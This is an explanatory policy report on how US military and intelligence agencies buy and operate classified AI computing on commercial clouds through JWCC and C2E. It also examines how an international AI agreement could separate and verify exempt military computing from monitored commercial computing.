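# Classified government AI on commercial clouds and frontier-lab models: separating exempt military computing from monitored commercial computing

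## Background: classified computing, frontier models and agreements on AI

Classified government AI is AI that military and intelligence agencies run on computers approved for secret information. In the United States, a growing share of this work runs on equipment owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. These companies are hyperscalers, meaning they run cloud data centers on a very large scale, and each sells the government a closed-off version of its commercial service. Since 2024, the agencies have also put models from the leading AI companies on these closed systems.

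Researchers have proposed international agreements under which the owners of large AI computers would report how they use them or let outsiders check. States will probably want to exempt their armed forces and intelligence services, as some existing AI laws already do. An agreement with this exemption would divide the world's AI computing into two categories. *Exempt computing* means the AI chips and workloads that the agreement leaves outside its ordinary monitoring because they serve military or intelligence purposes. *Monitored computing* means the chips and workloads whose owners must report on them or let others check them. The agreement would need a way to draw the line between the two and to check whether the parties respect it.

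### Chips, data centers and models

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of an AI model's computation. Each operation is called a FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, does roughly 10^15 FLOPs per second at the precision common in AI work. Newer chips are faster, so analysts count stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

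A data center is a building that supplies servers with power, cooling and fast connections, so that thousands of chips can work on a single task. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a company runs as a unit and rents out. Customers pay for computing time and usually don't know or care which chips did the work. A classified region is one that the government has accredited for Secret or Top Secret work. It is air-gapped, meaning that no ordinary network connection joins it to the public cloud or the internet. Software enters through cross-domain transfer, the controlled movement of data between networks of different classification.

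The models are very large sets of numbers called parameters. In training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the parameters each time to correct it. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with further data, such as an agency's own reports. Inference is running the model to get answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

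The three activities need very different amounts of hardware, and a rule of thumb shows how different. To process one token (a word or a piece of one), a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token costs about four more per parameter, because the computer has to work out the corrections. So:

- training takes about 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens) FLOP;
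- inference takes about 2 × (number of parameters) FLOP for each token.

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is modest by the standards of 2026. Training it takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 4,000 H100s about 65 days at 40 percent of their top speed. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much computation as about 45 billion such answers. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 200 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and one server with eight H100s has enough memory to run it.

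Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months, while a small office of analysts can use it on a single machine. Fine-tuning usually takes little computing by comparison, but heavy fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results, can approach the scale of a training run. An agreement that restricted "training" but allowed "fine-tuning", without setting a numerical limit on computing, could therefore permit runs almost as large as the ones it restricted.

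### Secrecy levels and the Pentagon's impact levels

The US government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Compartmented information is further restricted by subject, often to protect an intelligence source or method. Even a person with a Top Secret clearance cannot read it without separate admission to that compartment. Two teams in the same Top Secret building may therefore have no right to see each other's data or to know what the other team's computers are doing.

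The Pentagon has a second scale for cloud services, the impact level (IL), which grades how sensitive the data on a service may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets these rules, took over an older scheme with six levels. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 but kept the old numbers, so the scale has no level 1 or 3. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists the current levels.

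| Impact level | Data on the service |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data that need little protection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled technical data or health records |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
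| "IL7" | No definition in the 2025 guide |

For IL6, DISA accepts only clouds that serve the Pentagon or the federal government and that either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. The impact-level scale belongs to the Pentagon and grades only cloud services. Under the 2015 definition, hardware that an organization assembles for its own use is not a cloud service, so a military supercomputer that holds Secret data need not have an impact level.

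In May 2026, the War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", which made the last row of the table a practical question. The announcement did not define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) described it as covering data more restricted than IL6 allows.

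DISA's own papers suggest the same, but not conclusively. The 2015 guide left anything above Secret, including compartmented information, to other policies. At some point DISA added a section called "Beyond Level 6", presumably in the draft that went out for comment in June 2015. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016) records that the agency then removed the section "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". The 2025 guide still stops at IL6 and directs missions above Secret elsewhere.

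"IL7" is therefore most likely shorthand for Top Secret networks, perhaps including compartmented ones. It is unclear whether it covers every such network or only those the Pentagon controls. A negotiator who wrote "IL7" into an agreement would be using a term whose limits the Pentagon's own cloud guide does not define.

### What verification would involve

Verification means checking that all parties to an agreement follow its rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives the fullest account of how this would work for AI. It divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing obey the rules, which means checking that a model resulted from the training its owner described and has the properties its owner claims. They must also confirm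 that there are no *undeclared* uses, which means accounting for all the work done in known data centers and making sure that nobody has hidden ones.

The paper covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and most proposals target a similar scale. As the sums above show, training a frontier model or serving one to millions of people takes that much hardware. Universities and small firms mostly use less, so they need not be monitored. Chips are also easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. They are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that are often visible in satellite images.

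Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that tap the network between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- programs for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the parties' own intelligence services.

The first three would give the most detail, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat. According to the paper, states could probably get around them until research advances considerably. Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

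A military exemption weakens the second half of the job, because nobody accounts for the work done at an exempt data center, even though the site is known. How much this matters depends heavily on the size of the exemption. If a state had a million H100-equivalents and exempted one percent of them, those 10,000 chips could train the 100-billion-parameter model described above in about 26 days, unseen. A training run a hundred times larger, which is probably closer to what the leading companies now do, would take them seven years. A small exemption can therefore hide a lot of inference and some training, but hiding the training of a new frontier model would probably take a large one. The exemption also complicates the sixth method on the list, since the intelligence services that would watch other states' computing are among the main users of exempt computing at home.

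No agreement in force verifies AI computing, and recent diplomacy has not yet produced a verifiable rule about chips or data centers. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found only one concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China, a 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have since set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" from its 2027 presidency of the G20, with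 incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states for a framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

### One supplier, two customers

Guterres also told the Security Council in November that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In AI computing, both uses can run on the same chips and models. A hyperscaler might order 10,000 identical chips and install 9,000 of them in a commercial region, where a bank rents time to run a frontier model over loan applications. The other 1,000 might go into a classified region, where an intelligence agency runs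 the same model over intercepted messages. An agreement that exempts "military computing" seems to exempt the 1,000 but not the 9,000.

Then the agency asks for a version of the model that reads Persian better. The company's engineers fine-tune it on public text in the commercial region and send it across the air gap. It is unclear whether that fine-tuning run is exempt. It served an intelligence purpose, but it ran in the region that serves the bank, and the company may well sell the improved model to the bank too. Or suppose the agency uses only half of its chips and the company would like to use the rest. Inspectors cannot cross the fence around the chips, and anything that runs on them looks military from outside.

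The Pentagon's purchasing makes such cases likely. In a statement on awards to four AI companies, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) described a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI, in which the department would adapt the companies' existing products to military work.

Military computing is not always classified. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, is unclassified and had more than 1.3 million users within five months, by the War Department's count. Some national security systems run at IL5, which is also unclassified. DISA counts part of a commercial data center as the Pentagon's own premises if military personnel control it directly, so ownership of the building does not settle whether a site is military or commercial. When an agency rents bare infrastructure, the guide makes the company responsible for the servers and the agency responsible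 for the applications, so the company can report the number of chips but may need the agency to explain their use.

Anyone who has to draw the line, or judge whether a state has kept to it, therefore has to start by *finding* out how the government buys classified computing, how companies build and supply it, and which models run there. Only then can they *define* the exemption in words that fit the hardware, *count* the chips on each side, and *check* what the chips do. Checking is hardest inside an air gap, where there is no ordinary network to carry even an attestation, a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. To *inspect* a classified site, outsiders need some form of managed access, under rules that let the host protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Because allied governments rent classified clouds from the same American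 companies, the parties must also *attribute* each of those clouds to a state that will take responsibility for it. Much of the difficulty depends on the government's earlier *choice of site*, which can be a supercomputer of its own or a data-center hall next to one used by commercial customers such as banks.

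## How the US military buys classified cloud computing

The Pentagon buys commercial cloud computing at every classification level through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a set of parallel contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. These contracts, the orders placed under them and officials' remarks are the main public evidence of how much classified computing the military rents. They contain a fair amount of information about spending but very little about the hardware.

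### From JEDI to JWCC

JWCC replaced the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a plan to buy cloud computing from a single company. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It wanted the replacement to have several suppliers and to cover "all three security levels", in the words of its acting chief information officer (Lopez, *DOD Aims for New Enterprise-Wide Cloud by 2022*). At first it thought only Amazon and Microsoft could do the work. According to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*, the Pentagon added Google and Oracle after a market review found that both had improved. Google had stayed out of JEDI partly because its employees objected to military uses of its AI.

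The Defense Department invited Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to bid on the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability contract in November 2021 (GovCon Wire, *DOD Invites 4 Companies to Bid on Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability Contract*, 2021). All four won places on it on December 7, 2022 (Demarest, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*, 2022).

Amazon's copy of the contract is public, with redactions, as Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022). Orders to the four companies can total at most $9 billion, but the government guarantees each company only $100,000. The contract had a three-year base period and two option years, and the second option year would run from December 8, 2026 to December 7, 2027.

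The contract has separate lines for unclassified services (impact levels IL2, IL4 and IL5), Secret services (IL6) and Top Secret services. The Top Secret line, which has no impact level, also covers compartmented information and special access programs. Because providers bill each order against these lines, the Pentagon can add up what it spends at each classification level.

### How an order reaches a provider

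A unit that wants a classified cloud service usually starts with DISA, the agency that took over the contract in January 2023. DISA (2024) instructs units to complete an interview in an online system that prepares the purchasing documents. DISA's contracting office then lets the four companies compete, unless an exception applies, and places a task order with the winner. The process takes 45 business days on average, according to *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), a report from the military technology association AFCEA.

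The provider then opens accounts for the unit, whose staff can create servers and storage through a web portal without asking anyone. Each month the provider bills the unit for the amount of each service it used, at fixed prices. The provider must warn the contracting officer when spending reaches 75 percent of the limit on a line of the order, and must stop work before spending exceeds the limit. When the order ends, the contracting office takes back whatever the unit didn't spend, so an order's face value is often higher than the total billed.

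Units can also order without using a DISA contracting officer, DISA official Sharon Woods said in Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange 2023* (2023). Any authorized Pentagon contracting officer can place the order, and DISA receives a 1 percent fee. The provider lists these outside orders in a quarterly spreadsheet, so DISA can track all orders under the contract, including those it doesn't place.

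A single JWCC order may cover many uses. In June 2026 the Navy announced that it had placed one central order with each of the four companies, through which Navy and Marine Corps users would buy their cloud services (DVIDS, the military's news service). Even a complete list of JWCC orders would therefore not show what the military does with the computers.

### How much the military has ordered

The task order totals that officials give have risen quickly. Orders totaled just under $1 billion in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site. The trade publication MeriTalk (2025) reported $2.7 billion the next year. Its reporter Perez later reported more than $3.9 billion as of the last fiscal year, apparently the one that ended in September 2025. In June 2026 Jeff Marshall, who runs DISA's hosting and computing directorate, told MeriTalk that 205 orders had a "total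 lifecycle award" of just over $7.2 billion.

Some of the jump from $3.9 billion to $7.2 billion in about nine months may come from a change in what officials counted, because a life-cycle value normally includes later years of an order that the government has not yet agreed to pay for. But the Army placed large orders in 2025 and the Air Force was joining the contract, so some of the growth is probably real.

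AFCEA's report quotes Alee Long, DISA's program manager for JWCC, as saying that more than 200 orders had a life-cycle value of "just over $7 million", but "million" is almost certainly a slip for "billion" by either Long or the reporter. Marshall gave $7.2 billion for about the same number of orders in the same month. A total of $7 million would also contradict the totals above and make the average order worth about $35,000, less than the price of a single server with eight H100s.

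A third figure, from public spending data, is the roughly $1 billion that the Pentagon had *obligated*, or legally committed, under JWCC. This is about a seventh of the life-cycle value. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) cited the data in September 2026 from GovTribe, a company that compiles federal contract records. Amazon had $564 million (55 percent) and Microsoft $291 million (28 percent), while Oracle and Google shared the rest. Much of the gap between obligations and life-cycle value is probably spending expected in future years, but the public data may also leave out classified orders. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each accounts for without a list of any missing orders.

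The split by classification is even less certain. George Lamb, the Pentagon's director of cloud and software modernization, said in 2025 that about 50 percent of the $2.7 billion was for unclassified work, about 30 percent for classified work and "the remaining 10 percent" for top secret work. These shares add up to only 90 percent. Lamb may have rounded each share down to the nearest ten, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Top Secret orders were worth $270 million if none of the missing 10 percent was Top Secret, and $540 million if all of it was. Secret and Top Secret orders together were probably worth between $1.1 billion and $1.35 billion.

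Long said in 2026 that most of the workload was at "IL 6 and IL 5", but that combines Secret work (IL 6) with unclassified work (IL 5), so her statement is consistent with almost any split between the two. "Workload" may also refer to computing rather than spending.

JWCC also leaves out much of the military's cloud computing. At launch, the Pentagon required it only for Top Secret work, and services with their own cloud programs, such as the Air Force's Cloud One, did not have to move immediately. "I know there's a lot more out there", Lamb said of cloud spending outside the contract. JWCC orders therefore probably account for a larger share of the military's Top Secret cloud computing than of its Secret cloud computing.

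### The Unified Cloud Marketplace

DISA planned a successor called JWCC Next, then widened it in 2026 into the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. DISA's notice of May 2026, which FedOps (2026) reposted, described a single marketplace for every cloud service with the Pentagon's provisional authorization, "not limited to the current hyperscalers". Users will see three tiers, which DISA now plans to buy through two contracts:

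| Tier | Contract | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core | Hyperscalers that supply basic computing and software platforms |
| 2 | Premier | Smaller infrastructure companies, and sellers of software and platforms |
| 3 | Premier | Small businesses and newer companies, some still seeking authorization |

DISA asked for bids on Core on September 8, 2026, with a deadline of October 6. The contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion and can run for up to ten years. Marshall had projected an award between July and September 2027, shortly before JWCC's final option year would end. DISA expects to ask for bids on Premier in early 2027, according to Washington Technology. So in late 2026 the military was still buying through JWCC.

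The new contract will probably make exempt computing harder to separate from monitored computing. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Core is open to federal customers outside the military, so an order under it need not have a military purpose. Any US hyperscaler may bid, and Premier will add infrastructure companies that are not hyperscalers, so anyone who had listed four suppliers of exempt computing would have to revise the list.

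The plans also expand the role of AI. The draft requirements called for AI services at all levels of classification, including support for model training, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). They also covered movable modular data centers and computers that troops can carry or mount on vehicles. An exemption that listed only fixed sites would not cover this equipment.

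### The intelligence agencies' own contract

The intelligence agencies have a separate contract, the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), which the CIA awarded in 2020 to the four JWCC companies and IBM. As with JWCC, the companies compete for orders at different levels of classification. Forrester describes C2E as a multibillion-dollar contract, but there is no running public total of its orders, while DISA officials supply one for JWCC. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are also part of the Department of Defense. Military and intelligence spending therefore overlap, and a total for JWCC alone may miss a large part of exempt computing.

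In mid-2026 Amazon announced a program to bring more of this work onto its cloud. Intelligence agencies that move suitable workloads to Amazon under its existing contract can receive up to a total of $1 billion in credits through October 2030. CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would take part. Amazon says it wants to remove the migration costs that have kept some work on the agencies' own machines.

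The program is another reason for outsiders to be careful with spending figures. If an agency uses $10 million of computing and covers $4 million of it with credits, a record of payments shows only $6 million. The agency's use of Amazon's chips could grow while its payments stayed flat. The program could also move exempt computing from government buildings to a commercial supplier's data centers without adding any workload.

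Some classified computing isn't bought through a government cloud order. Amazon announced a service that lets defense contractors run their own classified work in an isolated environment, with Northrop Grumman as the first user. Because the contractor is the customer, these purchases need not appear under JWCC or C2E.

### What purchasing records reveal

Readers can compare what an outsider can see with what the government receives by using the JWCC contract and the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which sets out what the companies must supply.

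| | What the public can see | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The ceiling, officials' totals and some obligations by company | Monthly invoices, split by classification |
| Prices | The companies' ordinary commercial prices | A JWCC catalog that only Pentagon users can view |
| Sites | A minimum number of data centers | Their locations |
| Chips | No counts | Monthly counts of processor cores |
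| Workloads | Occasional remarks by officials and companies | The records of the units that placed the orders |

Under the requirements, each company had 18 months from the award to provide at least three data centers at each level, two of them at least 400 miles apart and inside US customs territory. The published statement leaves the list of locations blank. It also lets companies put classified and unclassified data centers at the same place, so the public can't work out the number of separate sites from the minimum.

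Cloud spending is a poor measure of AI computing, mainly because AI chips are only one of the things the money buys. The same orders can include storage, databases, ordinary processors, portable devices, help desks and training courses. To estimate the number of AI chips in use, an analyst would have to calculate:

average H100-equivalents in use = (yearly spending × share spent on AI chips) ÷ (price per H100-hour × 8,760 hours)

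Only the spending is known, and only roughly. If Lamb's lower figure for Top Secret orders, $270 million, covered three years of service, spending was $90 million a year. If 5 percent of that went on AI chips at $10 per H100-hour, it would pay for about 50 H100s running continuously. If 50 percent went on them at $2 per hour, it would pay for about 2,600. These prices and shares are illustrative, but none is absurd, and the results differ by a factor of 50. Fifty H100s could serve a modest number of analysts, while 2,600 could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the background section in a little over three months.

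Low government spending is weak evidence that a classified region holds few chips, because even a perfect estimate would cover only the chips the government rented. Providers normally install more than their customers need, and under consumption billing the government doesn't pay for the spare ones. A company that secretly trained a commercial model on those spare chips would have no reason to bill the government for them. Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its infrastructure in late 2025, about seven times the life-cycle value of all JWCC orders, but that figure doesn't show how many chips went into classified regions either.

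The companies' monthly reports to the Pentagon would be much more useful. The work statement requires each company to count the physical processor cores, including those in AI chips, that run its JWCC servers. Each company must count the cores available for future use, in total and in each availability zone (a part of a region with its own power and network connections). It must also compare its JWCC use with its total commercial and noncommercial use and capacity. This comparison is close to the ratio of exempt to monitored computing that an agreement would need, although JWCC also includes unclassified services.

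However, the statement's definitions do not specify what counts as a core. A standard H100 could count as one core, as 132 if the larger processing blocks are counted, or as 16,896 if the small arithmetic units are. Anyone converting the reports into H100-equivalents would also need the chip models. The reports cover how much hardware is in use but not what it computes. Companies must also mark any classified passages, so another government could not expect to see the reports in full.

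## How a classified cloud region is built, run and supplied

The military's cloud orders pay for time on a small number of classified regions, plus some portable machines. The four companies announce each region's name, opening date and the level of secrets it may hold, but not its address or chip count. Outsiders have to work out the rest from how the companies build, staff and update the regions.

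### The regions

| Offering | Level | Opened or authorized | Public information on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Top Secret-East | Top Secret | 2014 | Eastern US, going by the name |
| Amazon Secret (apparently now Secret-East) | Secret | 2017 | Eastern US, going by the name |
| Amazon Top Secret-West | Top Secret | 2021 | Over 1,000 miles from Top Secret-East |
| Amazon Secret-West | Secret | October 2025 | Western US |
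| Microsoft Azure Government Secret | Secret | Preview April 2019; IL6 by August 2021 | Three regions, over 500 miles apart |
| Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | August 2021 | More than one region, in separate areas |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Secret and Top Secret | April 2024; IL6 in May 2025 | Google's data centers or forward locations |
| Google air-gapped appliance | Secret | On sale July 2024; IL6 in May 2025 | Portable |
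| Oracle National Security Regions | Secret and Top Secret | Top Secret February 2022; IL6 in April 2024 | Three IL6 regions, in unnamed places |

In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract with Amazon for cloud services that all the intelligence agencies could use, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). Amazon launched Top Secret-East a year later and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified workloads. It then added a Secret region and a second, western region at each classification level. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives only approximate locations for the regions. AWS says the two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, and AWS (2025) places Secret-West in the western United States.

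AWS houses the availability zones of each region in separate facilities, so Amazon's four classified regions probably occupy at least eight buildings.

Microsoft's dates are harder to pin down. The trade publication GCN (2019) reported that two Secret regions were in private preview that April, with accreditation pending. When Microsoft later announced the IL6 authorization and a third region, its Secret cloud had more than 35 services. It had 73 by August 2021, according to Microsoft's announcement of its Top Secret cloud, so the authorization must have come between April 2019 and August 2021. The third region is probably in service, since Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists three accredited regions. One paragraph of Microsoft's *Azure Government for national security* still describes the third as only "announced", but that page is probably out of date. The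 Top Secret cloud became generally available on August 16, 2021, as Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021) reported.

Google mainly sells its classified cloud as a system that can be installed at different sites, rather than as a fixed region. *Defending sovereign workloads* (Banasik and Byrd, 2024) describes this system, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, as a disconnected private cloud. At a company conference in April 2024, Google vice president Leigh Palmer announced that it had been approved for Top Secret work (Palmer, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*). It can run in data centers that Google manages or in "forward deployed locations", according to Palmer (2025, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*). Google also sells a smaller version, the air-gapped appliance, which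 comes in a rugged case and can stay disconnected indefinitely. Intelligence Community News' *Google Distributed Cloud* dates the appliance's general release to July 2024. A government that wanted to list Google's classified computing would have to list individual installations, some of which move.

Oracle's record shows why it is hard to give a classified region a single opening date. Oracle (2020) announced its National Security Regions in September 2020, and Oracle (2022) reported that the Pentagon authorized them for Top Secret work 17 months later. The intelligence agencies gave their own Top Secret authorization in August 2023, according to Oracle (2023). Three regions received IL6 authorization in April 2024. Dating Oracle's classified computing from the announcement would therefore place the IL6 regions about three and a half years too early.

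The table also omits at least one kind of classified cloud. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, set up a cloud with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category, with its own rules, for information about nuclear weapons and related materials. NNSA (2026) described the cloud as the first authorized for such data across the agency's whole enterprise, and said it would host AI work on scientific discovery as well as weapons engineering. It is unclear whether the cloud runs inside one of Amazon's existing Secret regions or on separate hardware.

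### Site, approval, hardware and staff

The Pentagon's rules require a company that hosts its Secret data to use "dedicated cloud infrastructure" in a facility approved for classified processing at that level or higher, according to STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). A restricted section of an ordinary cloud service would not qualify.

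The building and the computer system need separate approvals. Microsoft and Oracle build to Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the standard for rooms and buildings that hold compartmented information, known as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). ICD 503 governs how the intelligence agencies approve the computer system. For Secret work, the Pentagon adds DISA's provisional authorization at IL6. It is provisional because each military unit must still approve its own use of the service.

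Approval then continues service by service for years. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened with just over 60 services. Oracle began with about 50 on the intelligence agencies' Top Secret networks and planned to add more through continuous accreditation. An AI service can therefore be added long after a region opens, without a new building or the announcement of a new region.

Hardware can also run before anyone has permission to use it. In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud. The service was already live and answering questions, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). Pentagon officials also had to wait for accreditation, according to *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (DefenseScoop, 2024). The accreditation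 date is therefore a poor guide to when the chips arrived, and a company may control working AI hardware inside a classified facility for weeks or months before it has any government users.

Buying that hardware is the least visible step. According to Palmer, Google holds the hardware in its air-gapped cloud to strict supply-chain requirements, and a security team examines selected components for weaknesses. Amazon says it will offer its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips in its government regions. It also sells time on both to commercial customers.

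It is much less clear whether the companies place separate orders for classified regions or draw on their general stock. Drawing on general stock is probably common, because it would be simpler and would avoid telling a supplier how many chips an intelligence agency is getting. If so, Nvidia's sales records would show how many chips Amazon bought, but only Amazon's own inventory would show which of them went into classified regions.

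Once the equipment is running, only US citizens with security clearances may operate it. AWS says it provides such staff around the clock for its Top Secret cloud. Oracle's cleared engineers work from their own secure operations centers and log faults in a system that runs on classified networks (Oracle, 2024). If an uncleared engineer wrote part of the commercial service, a cleared colleague has to repair the classified copy, using whatever documentation has been transferred to the classified side. The cleared engineers still work for the same company, and their managers may run both the commercial and classified businesses.

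### What goes in

An air-gapped region still has many users. Oracle cuts its regions off from the internet and from its own internal networks, but connects them to the government's isolated networks, such as SIPRNet for Secret information and JWICS for Top Secret. Agencies can also rent private lines to Amazon's and Microsoft's regions. Microsoft estimated that about 10,000 people could in theory access the GPT-4 service when it went live.

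Software has to come from outside, because the companies write it for their commercial customers first. Microsoft encourages agencies to work the same way and "build low and deploy high", which means developing software on less secret systems and then installing it on more secret ones. An update passes through these steps:

1. Engineers write and test the update on an unclassified system.
2. They submit it to a cross-domain system, which sits between the two networks.
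3. The system checks the files against its rules and passes them to the classified side.
4. Cleared staff, or automatic tools that they control, install the update.

The simplest cross-domain system is a one-way transfer device. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes a common design that uses a single strand of optical fiber. The less secret side has a light source and the more secret side has only a receiver, so a file can go in but no signal can come back along the strand, not even to confirm that the file arrived. A data guard is a more elaborate system that can handle several networks and inspects the content of each transfer.

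Amazon runs a service of this kind, called Diode, for its own regions. At the end of 2020, its only purpose was to control data flowing into the classified regions, according to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). Private companies could use it only to supply the government with data or services. AWS says Diode also carries compiled code, so a developer can send a new version of a program into a classified region almost automatically.

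Parts of the government were slower to automate. They often moved data between unclassified and classified systems by carrying compact discs from one machine to another, according to ExecutiveGov's *New DISA System Secures Cross-Domain Data Transfer*. DISA has since authorized Amazon's cross-domain system to move software and data between IL5 and IL6 in one of its development programs.

A model's weights (its parameters) presumably enter by one of these routes too, although the companies say little about it. Size is not an obstacle, since a link carrying one billion bits per second would deliver the 200-gigabyte model from the background section in about 27 minutes. Compact discs would be clumsier, because the model would fill 286 discs of 700 megabytes each. If the reviewers work quickly, a company can train a model in a commercial region one week and install it in a classified region the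 next.

Each new version of a model has to be brought into the classified region the same way. Microsoft's GPT-4 model was "static": it could read an agency's files but did not learn from them, so it would not change until someone replaced it.

### What may leave

Outward traffic is much more restricted. No data may leave Oracle's classified regions "without customer authorization and sanitization", according to its datasheet. The customer is normally a government agency, and sanitization means removing anything the receiving network is not allowed to hold.

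The rule is easy to apply to a report, because a reviewer can read it and delete the classified passages, but hard to apply to a model fine-tuned on secret data. The model may have memorized some of the data, and nobody can find out by reading through 100 billion parameters. Microsoft's William Chappell gave Manson a similar reason for keeping GPT-4 static: a model should not learn from users' questions and later reveal the information. Models fine-tuned on secrets will therefore probably stay inside the classified region.

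A model trained inside the classified region on purely commercial data contains no secrets to remove, so the agency could in principle approve its release, and the company could then sell it. The air gap would slow the transfer and leave a record of the approval, but would not prevent it. Another government would have no ordinary way to see the agency's decision.

JWCC requires monthly bills and counts of processor cores, so the companies must measure usage inside the region and report figures to someone outside it. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists billing among the services within its IL6 authorization. These reports may be classified, but the companies already have a routine for producing totals without disclosing what a customer computed, and monitoring could build on it.

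Oracle's rule covers data but not what happens to used hardware. If a company is allowed to move an AI chip from a classified region back to a commercial one, the number of exempt chips could change without any purchase or sale. If the company has to destroy the chip, inspectors would need proof that it did.

### What is apart and what is shared

Companies advertise classified regions both as completely separate from the commercial cloud and as the same product. Each description is right about different parts.

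| Part of the region | Apart or shared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Apart | Statements by all four companies |
| Staff with access | Apart | Statements by Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Accreditation | Apart | Government rules |
| Servers in use | Apart | Government rules for Secret data |
| Architecture and services | Largely shared | Statements by Microsoft and Oracle |
| Source code | Largely shared | Inference from matching services and imported updates |
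| Types of chip | Shared | Amazon's statement about its planned expansion |
| Chip orders | Probably shared | Inference |
| Corporate ownership | Shared | Public record |
| Campus | Sometimes shared, perhaps | JWCC allows it, but the companies do not name sites |
| Power supply | Sometimes shared, perhaps | Inference from a shared campus |

Oracle goes furthest, calling its classified regions "identical" to its full commercial ones. Microsoft says it used the same principles and architecture for its Secret cloud as for commercial Azure. If these statements are accurate, inspectors could study a commercial region to learn a good deal about its classified counterpart, such as how the company arranges its servers and what records its software keeps. They could also design and rehearse their methods in the commercial region without seeing any secrets. They would still not know how many chips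 the classified region has or what runs on them.

These statements come from sales material, however, and classified and commercial regions can't be "identical" in every detail. Classified regions have extra security controls, and their services need accreditation before use, so these regions will often be some versions behind. The comparison is weakest for Google, whose air-gapped cloud is a separate product for disconnected use.

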